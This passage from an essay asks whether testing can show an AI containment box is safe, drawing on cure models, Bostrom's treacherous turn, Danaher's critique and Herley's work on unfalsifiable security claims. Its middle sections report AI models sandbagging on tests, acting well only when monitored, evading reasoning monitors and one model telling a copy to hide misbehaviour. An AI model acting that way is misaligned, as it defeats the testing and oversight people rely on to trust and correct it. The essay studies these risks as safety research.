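In a trial with many cured patients, the curve of *S*(*t*) falls as people relapse and then flattens out. If some relapses come very late, the curve can look flat well before it reaches *p*, and researchers who read the flat part as the share of patients who are cured will overestimate that share. To avoid this, they must follow patients for at least as long as the latest possible relapse. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) lists follow-up of this length as one of two key assumptions, the other being that some patients really are cured. The engineer would need to test up to the highest level at which her measure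 could fail, and she can't assume that some measures never fail, because that is what she and her colleague disagree about.

Silva-Resende and colleagues fit a curve to the relapses seen so far and use it to estimate how much longer a study needs to run. This works only if the curve remains accurate beyond the data. The engineer has one measure and no failures, so she has nothing to fit a curve to. She could collect the records of many other measures, but then she would have to argue that hers resembles them. A hospital can also wait another five years for better data, but she can't test at level 8 until somebody builds a level-8 system.

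### Thresholds with no upper limit

The eight-level example favours the engineer, because once the measure has held at level 8, her colleague has no possible thresholds left. Nobody knows where the possible thresholds actually stop, or whether they stop at all. If they go on for ever, the colleague can't give them all the same probability, since any equal amount above zero would eventually add up to more than 1. His probabilities have to shrink at high levels, and how fast they shrink determines how quickly his claim becomes less probable as the measure holds at higher levels.

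The next table keeps the prior for "never fails" at 0.2 and spreads the other 0.8 in three ways. With the short tail, a measure that can fail has a one in ten chance of failing at each new level if it has held so far, so its chance of holding through *n* levels is *S*₀(*n*) = 0.9ⁿ. With the long tail, *S*₀(*n*) = 10/(10 + *n*), which falls much more slowly at high levels.

| Measure has held up to | "Never fails", thresholds stop at 8 | "Never fails", short tail | "Never fails", long tail |
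|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Level 6 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Level 8 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Level 20 | – | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Level 100 | – | above 0.99 | 0.73 |

"Never fails" reaches even odds after 6 levels if thresholds stop at 8, after 14 with the short tail, and after 30 with the long one. The objection becomes less probable in every case, and would continue to do so if the tests could go on forever. But the colleague can always slow this by choosing a longer tail. If he gives "never fails" a probability of exactly zero, no number of successes will change his mind, because multiplying or dividing zero leaves it at zero. This position is consistent, but it requires him to be certain that the measure has a threshold, and he would need a very good argument for that.

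A long tail gives much less protection to a claim about a particular level. Suppose superintelligence begins at level 20. With the long tail, the probability that the measure fails at or below level 20 falls from 0.53 to 0.28 once the measure has held at level 8. The same tests lower the probability that it fails at *some* level only from 0.80 to 0.69. The engineer's tests are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a system at level 20 will get out than against the claim that some imaginable system would.

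### Where a prior could come from

Treating all levels equally makes the prior depend on how someone has divided the scale, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the engineer split level 8 into ten finer levels and gave each the same probability as level 1, she would move most of the probability of failure to the top of the scale without learning anything about her measure. A better prior would draw on how the measure works and how people chose it.

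The best argument for a high threshold starts from how people develop safety measures. The engineer fixes every flaw her tests reveal before she proposes the measure. The finished version will therefore hold at the levels she tested, whether its threshold is just above them or doesn't exist. This gives the colleague good reason to put little probability on low thresholds and a lot on high ones. He can add that a more capable system may have ideas that no weaker system would try. The Vigenère cipher, which Giovan Battista Bellaso described in 1553, was reputed to be unbreakable for about three centuries. In 1863 Friedrich Kasiski published a general method for breaking it, which used repeated stretches of the coded text to work out the length of the key. The earlier failed attempts had been poor evidence of whether the cipher would withstand his method.

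The best case for no threshold is a proof, or a well-tested physical law, that leaves an attacker nothing to discover. The one-time pad is a cipher whose key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the coded text then reveals nothing about the message except its length, because every message of that length fits it equally well. More intelligence doesn't help. If someone had tested both ciphers on amateur codebreakers in 1800, both would have held, and the results would have given no hint that only one of them could be broken. Shannon's proof separates them without any test at a higher level. (It does not stop anyone from stealing the key.)

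The engineer's box has parts of both kinds. For the sealed hardware, she can use physics to show that no signal strong enough to carry a message gets through the walls, so she can reasonably give "never fails" a high prior. She has no such proof about the people who read the text channel, so her colleague has the better case there for a high threshold.

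## What if the system is only pretending to be contained?

The calculation with eight levels of capability assumed that each test correctly shows whether the engineer's measure held. A system that could leave her computer, but stayed because it had worked out that she was testing it, would break that assumption. So far her colleague has mostly replied that the system was too weak, but he is harder to answer if he replies that it was pretending.

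### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a future in which AI systems drive trucks and aim weapons. The systems make deadly mistakes at first, but fewer as they become more capable, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a new general-purpose system in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. The more intelligent the system becomes, the better it behaves, so the researchers let it out, with disastrous results.

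Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The system cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own aims without warning once it is strong enough that human opposition no longer matters. Every test before the turn gives a good result, whatever those aims are.

He warns against reading the idea too narrowly. A system might accept its own shutdown, or malfunction in a reassuring way, if it expected the engineers to build a successor with similar aims and trust it more. In another version, the system hides nothing at first. It aims to make its sponsor happy, so it gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes intelligent enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. No earlier test could have revealed this plan, because the system had not thought of it yet. That version is a case of "not smart enough". Only the versions in which a system hides its abilities or aims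 change what a successful test means.

When the colleague says that the system was too weak, he still accepts that the box held it, and the engineer can respond by testing stronger systems. Each success leaves fewer capability levels at which the box could first fail. When he says that the system was pretending, he doesn't accept even that the box held it, and testing a stronger system may not help because it would probably be better at pretending. As the tested systems become more capable, the first reply gets weaker and the second gets stronger, so someone willing to use both always has a good one.

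### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher, a lecturer in law at Galway, compares Bostrom's argument to a reply that some religious believers give to the problem of evil.

A perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow gratuitous evil, which is suffering that no greater good requires. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that this suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and therefore God probably does not exist. Sceptical theists reject the step from "doesn't seem" to "probably isn't". They say people have no good reason to think the goods they know about are representative of all the goods there are, including those only God would know about.

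Critics of Bostrom's argument suggest testing an AI system before release. They would keep it in a box with a simulated world, watch how it behaves over many trials, and let it out only if it seemed safe. Danaher calls this the empirical testing objection. It also relies on an inference from how something seems to how it is. Bostrom rejects that inference because of the treacherous turn, in which an AI could behave safely during testing and become dangerous later. Like the sceptical theists, he appeals to a mind whose plans people may be unable to follow.

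Danaher considers whether Bostrom means to block the step completely, since some amount of evidence might satisfy him. He thinks Bostrom intends something close to this. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI, doubts that designers will allow for it, and warns against reading it narrowly. He also thinks people should take a possible catastrophe seriously even if it is unlikely. But this last point may count against Danaher's reading. If a probability of 5 or 10 per cent is enough to take seriously, as Danaher suggests it could be, Bostrom can accept that good test results make disaster much less likely, as long as that much risk remains.

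Danaher admits that the two cases differ. Theists believe that God is as intelligent and powerful as anything could be, and that he created everything, so that the whole world is evidence of his intentions. Neither is true of a superintelligence. Sceptical theists also doubt what we can infer from apparent evil, while Bostrom doubts what we can infer from apparent good behaviour. Danaher thinks the cases are still similar despite these differences. He also grants that belief in God affects nearly everything else a person believes, while belief in the treacherous turn affects only how people deal with AI.

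Even so, Bostrom's argument could have troubling consequences. Critics of sceptical theism imagine a believer who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree. If he can't tell which suffering serves a greater good, he can't tell whether he should rescue the child. Danaher sees a similar problem in Bostrom's idea that a system might hide its intelligence. If that is possible, a dangerous system may exist already. Perhaps Google's self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, was hiding its intelligence until it had a chance to act.

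Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. The first is a *reductio*, an argument that rejects an idea because it leads to absurdity. People successfully rely on past performance whenever they build AI systems, and it seems absurd to stop. He compares the treacherous turn to David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. That argument has merit, but everyone rightly ignores it in daily life. On this view, AI may still be dangerous, but careful testing remains a good guide.

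The second conclusion is that, if Bostrom is right, people should go further than he does by stopping all AI research and hoping that no existing system has already made the turn. The differences from theism support this conclusion, because engineers see an AI system mainly in an artificial box, while a believer can look for signs of God's intentions everywhere. The usefulness of AI doesn't weaken the argument, since people couldn't know whether a system that benefits them now will harm them later.

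Danaher does not choose between these conclusions. He asks people in the debate to settle how possible something must be before it counts, which he calls the modal standard. He suspects the existing standard is absurdly low. Few academics seem to have taken up the question, at least in work that cites him. The University of Galway's page for *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* lists 14 citations.

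One way to set the standard is to ask how probable concealment is. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction from experience, so it gives no reason to trust one less than another. The treacherous turn does give such a reason, just as a restaurant that knows when the hygiene inspector is coming gives her weaker evidence than one that doesn't. This difference weakens the *reductio*. The *a fortiori* argument has a similar problem, because it treats a bare possibility as a reason to stop everything. Nobody had evidence that Watson could do far more than it showed, let alone that it knew to hide this.

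### The threshold example with concealment

We can add concealment to the example with eight levels, which gave a probability of 0.2 to "never fails" and 0.1 to each possible threshold. Suppose the engineer runs a single test, at level 3, and sees no escape. If nothing can be hidden, this rules out the first three thresholds and raises "never fails" to 0.29. Now let *q* be the probability that a system able to defeat the measure conceals this. The three low thresholds would then produce the same clean result with probability *q*, so Bayes' rule gives:

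P(never fails | clean result at level 3) = 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.3*q*)

If the system conceals its ability half the time, the probability of "never fails" rises from 0.2 to about 0.24, but if it always conceals its ability, the probability stays at 0.2. The next table gives the results for a single clean test at three levels.

| Level of the test | No concealment | Conceals half the time | Conceals nine times in ten | Always conceals |
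|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Level 6 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Level 8 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Concealment weakens the test most at the highest level. Without concealment, a clean test at level 8 would prove that the measure never fails. If systems pretend to be contained half the time, the same result leaves only a one-in-three chance that the measure never fails.

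Whether more tests would help depends on why systems conceal their abilities. If a capable system has an independent 50% chance of concealing them in each test at level 8, five clean results raise the engineer's probability for "never fails" to 0.89. But if half of all capable systems always conceal their abilities and the other half never do, she learns no more from testing one system five times than from testing it once, and her probability stays at one in three.

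Weak systems may also be unable to conceal anything. Suppose that concealment is impossible up to level 5 and certain from level 6. The engineer's first five tests then count in full and raise the probability of "never fails" to 0.40, but later clean results don't change it. Knowing the level at which concealment begins would therefore help her a lot.

Testing is useless only if the system is certain to hide its escape at every level a researcher tests. A colleague who claims this is predicting that no test will ever show an escape. If a system visibly gets out, he was right that it could defeat the box but wrong that it would hide this, and he can't say afterwards that he expected the result.

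### Can concealment itself be tested?

Bostrom allows for a brief period before a system realises that it needs to deceive people, which he calls the "conception of deception". He thinks it may be very short, because the system could quickly hide that it has had the idea. Still, unless systems learn to deceive perfectly all at once, clumsy attempts should appear before skilful ones. If researchers had looked hard at increasingly capable systems and found no such attempts, that would have been some evidence against the treacherous turn.

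Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that systems are now capable enough to scheme but can't yet hide it completely, and that this period is ending. Researchers have used this period to study systems that underperform on purpose and systems that notice when they are being tested.

#### Deliberate underperformance

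Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, sometimes underperformed on tests to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than OpenAI's earlier o3.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a similar test of o3. The model answered questions after learning that a high score would have a bad consequence, such as losing abilities and not being deployed. It was not told to care about this. The share of samples in which it misbehaved rose from 1.7 per cent at the end of one stage of training to 10.8 per cent in the released model. In a control version, a low score would prevent deployment instead. During the earlier stage of training, the model reasoned more and more about being tested, but only in the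 version that gave it a reason to do badly. This suggests that the incentive mattered, since a general habit of talking about tests would have shown up in both versions.

These are cases that researchers caught. To find out how many they would miss, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. ("Sandbagging" means hiding an ability.) One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform in certain conditions. A second team had to find out which ones. After up to 160 hours of work, it had classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three of the other models. In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. They found the underperformer they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

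The auditors did worse than chance, so their verdict that a model was hiding nothing would have been very weak evidence. The contest was small, though, and the models underperformed because people had trained them to. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system with its own reasons for underperforming might be easier or harder to catch.

They also found, more encouragingly, that brief training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model. An engineer who can do this can measure an ability without knowing whether the system was hiding it. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was less useful for telling them apart from the underperforming ones. It also may not work as well on systems that nobody deliberately trained to underperform.

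#### Awareness of being tested

A system can behave well just for a test only if it suspects that it is being tested. In work published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for signs of this suspicion in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. During one stretch of o3's training, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in a test of its behaviour rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that this happened even though the training contained no such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

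Noticing a test is harmless if it doesn't change what the system does. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers removed remarks about testing from its reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks. Other things clearly affected its behaviour as well. Hobbhahn also worries about the roughly 80 per cent of samples without any such remark, since a model could notice a test and not mention it.

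Other evidence suggests a weaker effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models which say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. It also cites a study which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The 20.6 per cent measures how often a model mentioned a test. It is therefore not an estimate of *q*, which is how often a system that could defeat a measure would hide that ability.

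Researchers can also ask models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's series did best. But this method assumes that the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has checked.

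Looking inside a model avoids that assumption. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using only the internal activity of six models, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the models' internal activity contains this information, but not that the models use it.

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how a model's behaviour changed when it was watched. The researchers gave a model the aim of helping as many people as possible, then rewarded it for following company rules that were bad for customers, such as recommending an expensive plan to everyone. They rewarded it only in monitored sessions, so a model that complied only when watched would earn the same reward as one that always complied. Before this training, the model complied more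 often when watched by between 1 and 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Afterwards the gap was between 43 and 95 points. A control model without the added aims showed no such behaviour on two of the three tasks and only some on the third, so the result depends on aims the researchers added.

The reward alone couldn't show which of the two kinds a model was, just as a test with no escape can't show whether a system is contained or only pretending to be. The researchers could tell because they also saw what the model did when it thought nobody was monitoring it. Concealment is therefore testable as long as a system can be wrong about when people are watching. The colleague will say that a superintelligence would not make this mistake.

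#### When there are fewer warning signs

If systems conceal things clumsily before they learn to do it well, a drop in visible signs could mean that they have become more honest or that they have become better at hiding. Apollo Research had to interpret such a drop in 2026. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI warned in its documentation against simply taking the drop as good news.

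Schoen and Nitishinskaya had the same difficulty with o3. In a test that pushed the model to falsify records, it misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of samples at the end of one stage of training and in 0.7 per cent at release. Its reasoning about being judged or monitored fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. They say the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned to leave such reasoning out, and that they are still working on how to tell which.

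METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, went further after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It said that if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, it could become *more* worried about catastrophe, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This resembles Earl Warren's reasoning about the missing saboteurs, but METR has a better case because it had evidence that models try to conceal things, including reports of one model telling another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR also said what would worry it before seeing the next model.

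By conservation of expected evidence, METR can hold this view only if some other result would make it less worried. Transformer quotes an assessment that treated the model's open misbehaviour as "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", which is consistent with this requirement. An evaluator who became more worried whether they saw many bad signs or few would be using the escape clause. METR proposes looking for different evidence. It says that tests before release can't settle the matter, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

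Some evaluators have already decided that a clean result can be too weak to support a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions one that declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limit on its results. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra reports that the model could evade monitoring of its written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed it to.

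The engineer can test the systems she is able to build to estimate *q* for them. Like the UK team, she can train some to hide an ability, mix them with honest ones, and count how many her checks catch. Her colleague may reply that a superintelligence would fool any check she could devise. This is the circumvention objection again, applied to her checks instead of her box, and she can ask him which check would fail and at what level.

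## How does the objection compare with security claims that cannot be proved wrong?

People who defend computers against human attackers also argue about threats that nobody has seen yet. They often say that a system is insecure unless its owner takes some precaution, and it is hard to find evidence that would prove them wrong. Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. He wrote mostly about passwords, but his argument applies to much of what the engineer's colleague says about her box.

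### Why nobody can observe security

A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. Security is partly about the future, so years without trouble don't rule out a break-in tomorrow.

Waiting cannot refute a prediction that has no deadline. If someone claims that a thief will guess the six-character password to a bank account, a successful guess would prove the claim, but no number of years without one could refute it. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but someone who thought it insecure could still have said that it had not been guessed yet.

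The same problem affects claims that a precaution is necessary. Suppose someone claims that a system must follow a certain rule to be secure, such as using passwords of at least eight characters. If "secure" means that the system will avoid harm, refuting the claim would require finding a system that breaks the rule and will still avoid harm. Nobody can observe that a system will avoid harm, so no observation can refute the claim, even if the rule is as arbitrary as choosing passwords only on Tuesdays.

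A sufficiency claim is the reverse, that every member of *X* is in *Y*. One failure refutes it, just as one escape would refute the engineer's claim about the box.

People easily move from claiming that a security measure is enough to claiming that it is necessary, because the same evidence seems to support both claims. For example, each year that a long password stays safe fits both the claim that long passwords are enough and the claim that they are necessary. Later observations can refute the first claim but not the second.

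Herley argues that a proof doesn't help, because its conclusion contains nothing that wasn't already in its assumptions. Any proof that a precaution is necessary has to rest on the assumption that attackers will do something in particular, such as try every short password. If that assumption includes no date by which they will do it, no observation can refute it either.

### A hundred passwords

Herley describes the result as a ratchet. A new attack, or just speculation about one, can add a precaution to the list, but no observation can show that a precaution was never needed. Over the years, experts have told people to choose long, random passwords, use a different one for every account, change them regularly and never write them down.

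Herley works out what some of this advice would require of a person with 100 accounts. He supposes that each password contains 40 random bits, which makes it about as hard to guess as eight or nine random letters. The person also has to remember which password belongs to which account, and there are 100! ways to match them up:

100 × 40 + log₂(100!) ≈ 4,000 + 525 = 4,525 bits

That is like memorising the first 1,362 places of pi. Someone who learned the passwords in alphabetical order of account could skip the extra 525 bits, but the other 4,000 would still be too many. Experts had ended up saying that people needed to do something almost nobody could do.

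Each rule may still be sensible on its own. Using a different password for every account stops a thief who steals one password from opening the other accounts. But it doesn't follow that anyone who reuses a password will come to harm. Herley calls that inference "denying the antecedent" in the slides for a talk, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*. For example, an umbrella keeps its owner dry, but people without umbrellas also stay dry when it doesn't rain.

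Experts did eventually find out that some of the advice was wrong, but Herley says in an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), that this took decades. Herley and van Oorschot explain part of the delay in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017). In 1978, Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended passwords with digits and special characters, expecting this to push people towards random-looking strings. They also recommended that computers store passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to check whether people were choosing such strings. When researchers finally obtained good data, they found that the character rules did not have the expected effect.

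Those researchers refuted the prediction that had made "you need a special character to be secure" seem reasonable. They did not refute the claim itself, because nobody can. So evidence can remove the reason for a precaution even though it can't prove the precaution unnecessary, and the ratchet is less rigid than Herley's theorem might suggest. The engineer could do the same with the circumvention objection by looking for testable predictions behind it.

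### The objection in Herley's terms

"This measure will be defeated" is a prediction without a deadline, so however many years pass without a defeat, the colleague can say it is still to come, as the critic of Herley's password could.

The objector usually adds the condition that the system must be sufficiently intelligent. Herley discusses a very similar phrase, "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". He calls such conditions elastic because nobody can ever show convincingly that an attacker has met them. If a hacker gives up after a month, perhaps she wasn't motivated enough. Herley and van Oorschot make a more general point about vague claims, using the example that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Every Scotsman who goes without sugar supports the claim, and any who takes it can be dismissed as not a true Scotsman.

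Herley also divides the assumptions in any security argument into those about what attackers cannot do and those about what they can do. The engineer assumes that her system cannot send a signal through the walls of the box, and a successful escape would prove her wrong. Her colleague assumes that a superintelligence can find a way through any wall. No failed attempt can disprove this, because a better attempt might have succeeded.

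Experience could therefore prove the engineer wrong, but not her colleague. This doesn't make her right, and a cautious designer has good reason to assume that attackers can do a lot.

Both halves of Herley's division need a qualification here. He assumes that people recognise harm when it happens, but the engineer would not discover her mistake if the system escaped and hid its escape. Failed attempts cannot refute an assumption about what attackers can do, but a well-tested physical law sometimes can, as in the case of signals passing through the walls of the box.

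### Precautions added and precautions rejected

The security claims Herley criticized are always used to argue for one more precaution, while the circumvention objection is used to argue against whatever precaution someone has just proposed. Suppose a researcher points out that an AI system might send messages by varying how much electricity its computer uses. A security official would add a filter to the power supply. The engineer's colleague would say that this is the sort of thing he had in mind, and that the system will find another way around the safety measures once the filter is in place.

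Neither the official nor the engineer's colleague can learn from a mistake of this kind. If the filter is useless, the official will keep wasting money and effort on it, because no observation can show that it was unnecessary. If the engineer abandons a box that would have held, its protection is lost and her colleague will never find out, because nobody can observe a box that was never built.

The two kinds of claim are also logically connected. If no system is secure, then *Y*, the set of secure systems, is empty. Every statement about all its members is then true because there can be no counterexample, just as it is true that all unicorns in London are purple. The strongest form of the objection therefore implies that every precaution is necessary for security, including the power filter and choosing passwords on a Tuesday. It also implies that no precaution is enough, so an engineer who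 accepts it has no reason to choose one over another.

Even if the colleague shows that a box is not enough, he needs a separate argument that it is not worth having. A box might stop every system below some high level of capability, or delay an escape by a week, and either benefit could justify building it. He can avoid this problem by objecting to the project itself rather than to the box, but then he has to explain why the box makes so little difference to the risk.

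Suppose the engineer can afford either a metal-lined room or a second person to read everything the system writes. The official tells her that both are necessary, and her colleague tells her that a superintelligence would get around both. She still doesn't know which to pay for. Computer-security experts have similar trouble with ordinary advice. Herley cites a survey in which 231 of them disagreed greatly about which recommendations mattered most.

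### Security as a matter of degree

One reply to Herley is that security comes in degrees. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls Herley's conclusion "both true and not true". He agrees that it is easier to demand four more rounds of scrambling in a cipher than to argue that they are unnecessary. But he points out that people can still estimate and compare what different precautions cost and achieve, though this is often more of an art than a science. A reader of his post makes the related point that a system may be secure against a neighbor but not against the NSA.

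Another reader gives an example of the ratchet moving backwards. When self-spreading programs called worms were common, companies almost immediately repaired the flaws that worms could use. As worms became rarer, companies returned to their normal repair schedule. Nobody had proved that the rush was unnecessary, but it no longer seemed worthwhile.

Herley had anticipated the point about degrees. He replies that "this precaution improves security" can be as hard to refute as "this precaution is necessary". If people who take a precaution come to no less harm than people who don't, its defenders have three good excuses:

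- The precaution may be a backup. Passengers on ships with lifeboats do no better than other passengers until a ship sinks.
- Attackers may have found an easier way in for now, and may turn to this one later.
- The attack may be too rare to show up. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would need to follow millions of users for several years.

As with the escape clause, each excuse may be true, but someone willing to use all of them can't be proved wrong. In a comment on Schneier's post, Herley agrees that people should talk more about cost-effectiveness, but he says they will make little progress if someone can always override the fact that a precaution has made no visible difference by appealing to a sufficiently motivated attacker.

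Treating safety as a matter of degree is more of a problem for the engineer's colleague than for Herley. If the question is how much a box reduces the risk, showing that some imaginable mind could get out doesn't settle whether to use the box. The colleague would have to say how likely an escape is with the box and without it.

### Attackers who adapt

Security people also reply that their opponents, unlike storms, can think. A burglar can study a lock and change his plan when the owner changes the lock. A defense's past success is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep working, so it seems reasonable to prepare for attacks that nobody has seen.

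Herley and van Oorschot answer that security isn't the only field that deals with adversaries. Living things also have to survive them, and biologists who study evolving diseases still make claims that evidence could refute. People in unscientific fields often claim that their subject is unique, so the two think that making this claim reflects badly on security.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever opponent excuses them from saying what would prove them wrong, but it doesn't show that we can learn much about future attackers from tests against current ones. The comparison with disease is also weaker for AI than for most of security, because bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug but can't read the plan for the drug trial, as an AI might read the plan for its own test. An opponent's ability to adapt is a reason to design a box cautiously and give less weight to the box's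 past successes, but it isn't evidence that a particular opponent will get out.

Software-security researcher Marcel Böhme begins *Guarantees in Security* (2024) by arguing that people must assume any sufficiently large software system contains flaws an attacker could use. This sounds very like the circumvention objection. He compares security tools to fishing nets and says some fish will slip through any net. No search could refute the claim that such flaws exist, for the same reason that no search could refute "every substance has a solvent".

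Böhme proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as he thinks scientific theories and mathematical theorems do. In his proposal, defenders build a protection and look hard for an attack that beats it. When they find one, they repair the system and the method that missed the flaw in a way that also covers similar attacks, then search again.

One of his examples is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof that the code has certain properties, including keeping secrets. Four years after they proved this, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in processor timing, which the proof had not covered. The developers learned more from seeing what they had left out than they would have from being told that some flaw must exist.

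This method works only if defenders notice a failure and survive it. The colleague can fairly say that there may be no second try against a superintelligence. But the engineer can collect counterexamples from the weaker systems that come first and learn something from each about where her box fails.

### Stating the conditions

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. "Lifeboats improve safety" is hard to test on voyages where nothing goes wrong. It becomes easy to test when restated as "When ships sink, more passengers survive if there are lifeboats," because finding that survival is the same without them would refute it.

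The engineer can do this with her second reader. She plans to give systems eight hours to get a forbidden message out, and predicts that fewer will succeed if two people read the text channel than if one does. She then runs both versions. If about as many messages get out either way after many trials, she has good evidence that the second reader is a waste of money under those conditions. She can test the metal-lined room in a similar way and compare the results to get the ranking that neither the official nor her colleague could provide.

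Safe makers have long used this approach. The American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, rates burglary-resistant safes under a standard called UL 687. UL (2009) lists ten types, which differ in what the testers may use and which parts of the safe they attack. Four of them are:

| Class | Means of attack | Minutes | Part of the safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Tools | 15 | Door and front face |
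| TRTL-30 | Torches and tools | 30 | Door and front face |
| TL-30X6 | Tools | 30 | Door and body |
| TXTL-60X6 | Torches, explosives and tools | 60 | Door and body |

According to the dealer Safe and Vault Store, the minutes count only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take much longer. Under the standard, a TL-15 safe fails if testers open the door or make a six-square-inch hole right through the door or front face, according to *Burglary Rating Classification*, a guide from another dealer, Security Safe Store.

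A sufficiently well-equipped burglar could open any of these safes, and no safe maker denies it, but that doesn't help a jeweller decide whether to pay more for a TL-30 than for a TL-15. The ratings do help, and they can be wrong. If a crew cut through the door of a TL-15 safe with ordinary hand tools in ten working minutes, the jeweller would have good reason to distrust its rating.

The conditions also limit what a rating covers. A burglar who cuts through the back of a TL-15 safe has not contradicted its rating, because testers attack only the front. Buyers therefore have to ask whether the test resembles the attack they expect. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), which covers buildings, defines the threat by the attackers' tools, their number and the sophistication of the attack. Sophistication is the hardest of these to specify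 for AI, because the engineer can't hire a superintelligence to run the test as UL can hire people who are good at opening safes.

### Public challenges

Cryptographers have to assume that attackers cannot do certain things. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor the product, which means recovering the two primes from it. The widely used RSA encryption system would be insecure if factoring were easy.

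Moni Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), asks how easily someone could show that such an assumption is false. He imagines Alice, a cryptographer who has invented a new way of signing messages. Her proof that it is secure assumes something very close to "nobody can forge these signatures", so her colleague Bob learns very little from it. In the same way, the engineer learns very little from being told that a sufficiently intelligent system would get out if "sufficiently intelligent" means "able to get out".

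In Naor's scheme, an assumption has to state that no method lets an attacker solve problems of size *n* within time *t* with a probability greater than *ε*, and it has to specify all three numbers. Naor also wants the designer to be able to publish a challenge that someone could solve if the assumption were false, and whose solution is easy to check.

A single public challenge can fail to reveal that a security assumption is false. Suppose the assumption is that no method can factor more than one in a million numbers of a certain size within a year, and someone finds a method that factors two in a million. The assumption is false, but if the designer publishes one random number as a challenge, the new method will almost certainly fail on it. Naor's solution is to let challengers choose from a very large set of numbers, which the designer can describe briefly without listing them all. Someone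 with the new method will then very probably find a number in the set that it can factor.

Naor sorts assumptions by how practical such a challenge is. He calls the assumption that factoring is hard "efficiently falsifiable", because the challenge is short and anyone can check an answer quickly. The somewhat stronger assumption behind RSA is only "falsifiable", because the designer may have to publish a very long list of problems. An assumption is "somewhat falsifiable" if a judge might have to run the challenger's program to see whether it works.

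Some assumptions don't fit any of these grades. One is that anyone who can produce a certain kind of pair of numbers must know the secret number that links them, meaning that for every program that produces such pairs, some program also produces the secret number. To refute this, a challenger would have to show that for some pair-producing program, no such second program exists. The assumption is an all-and-some statement, like the claim that for every safety measure there is some level of intelligence that defeats it. Herley's division is a little too simple, because even some assumptions about what attackers cannot do are very hard to refute.

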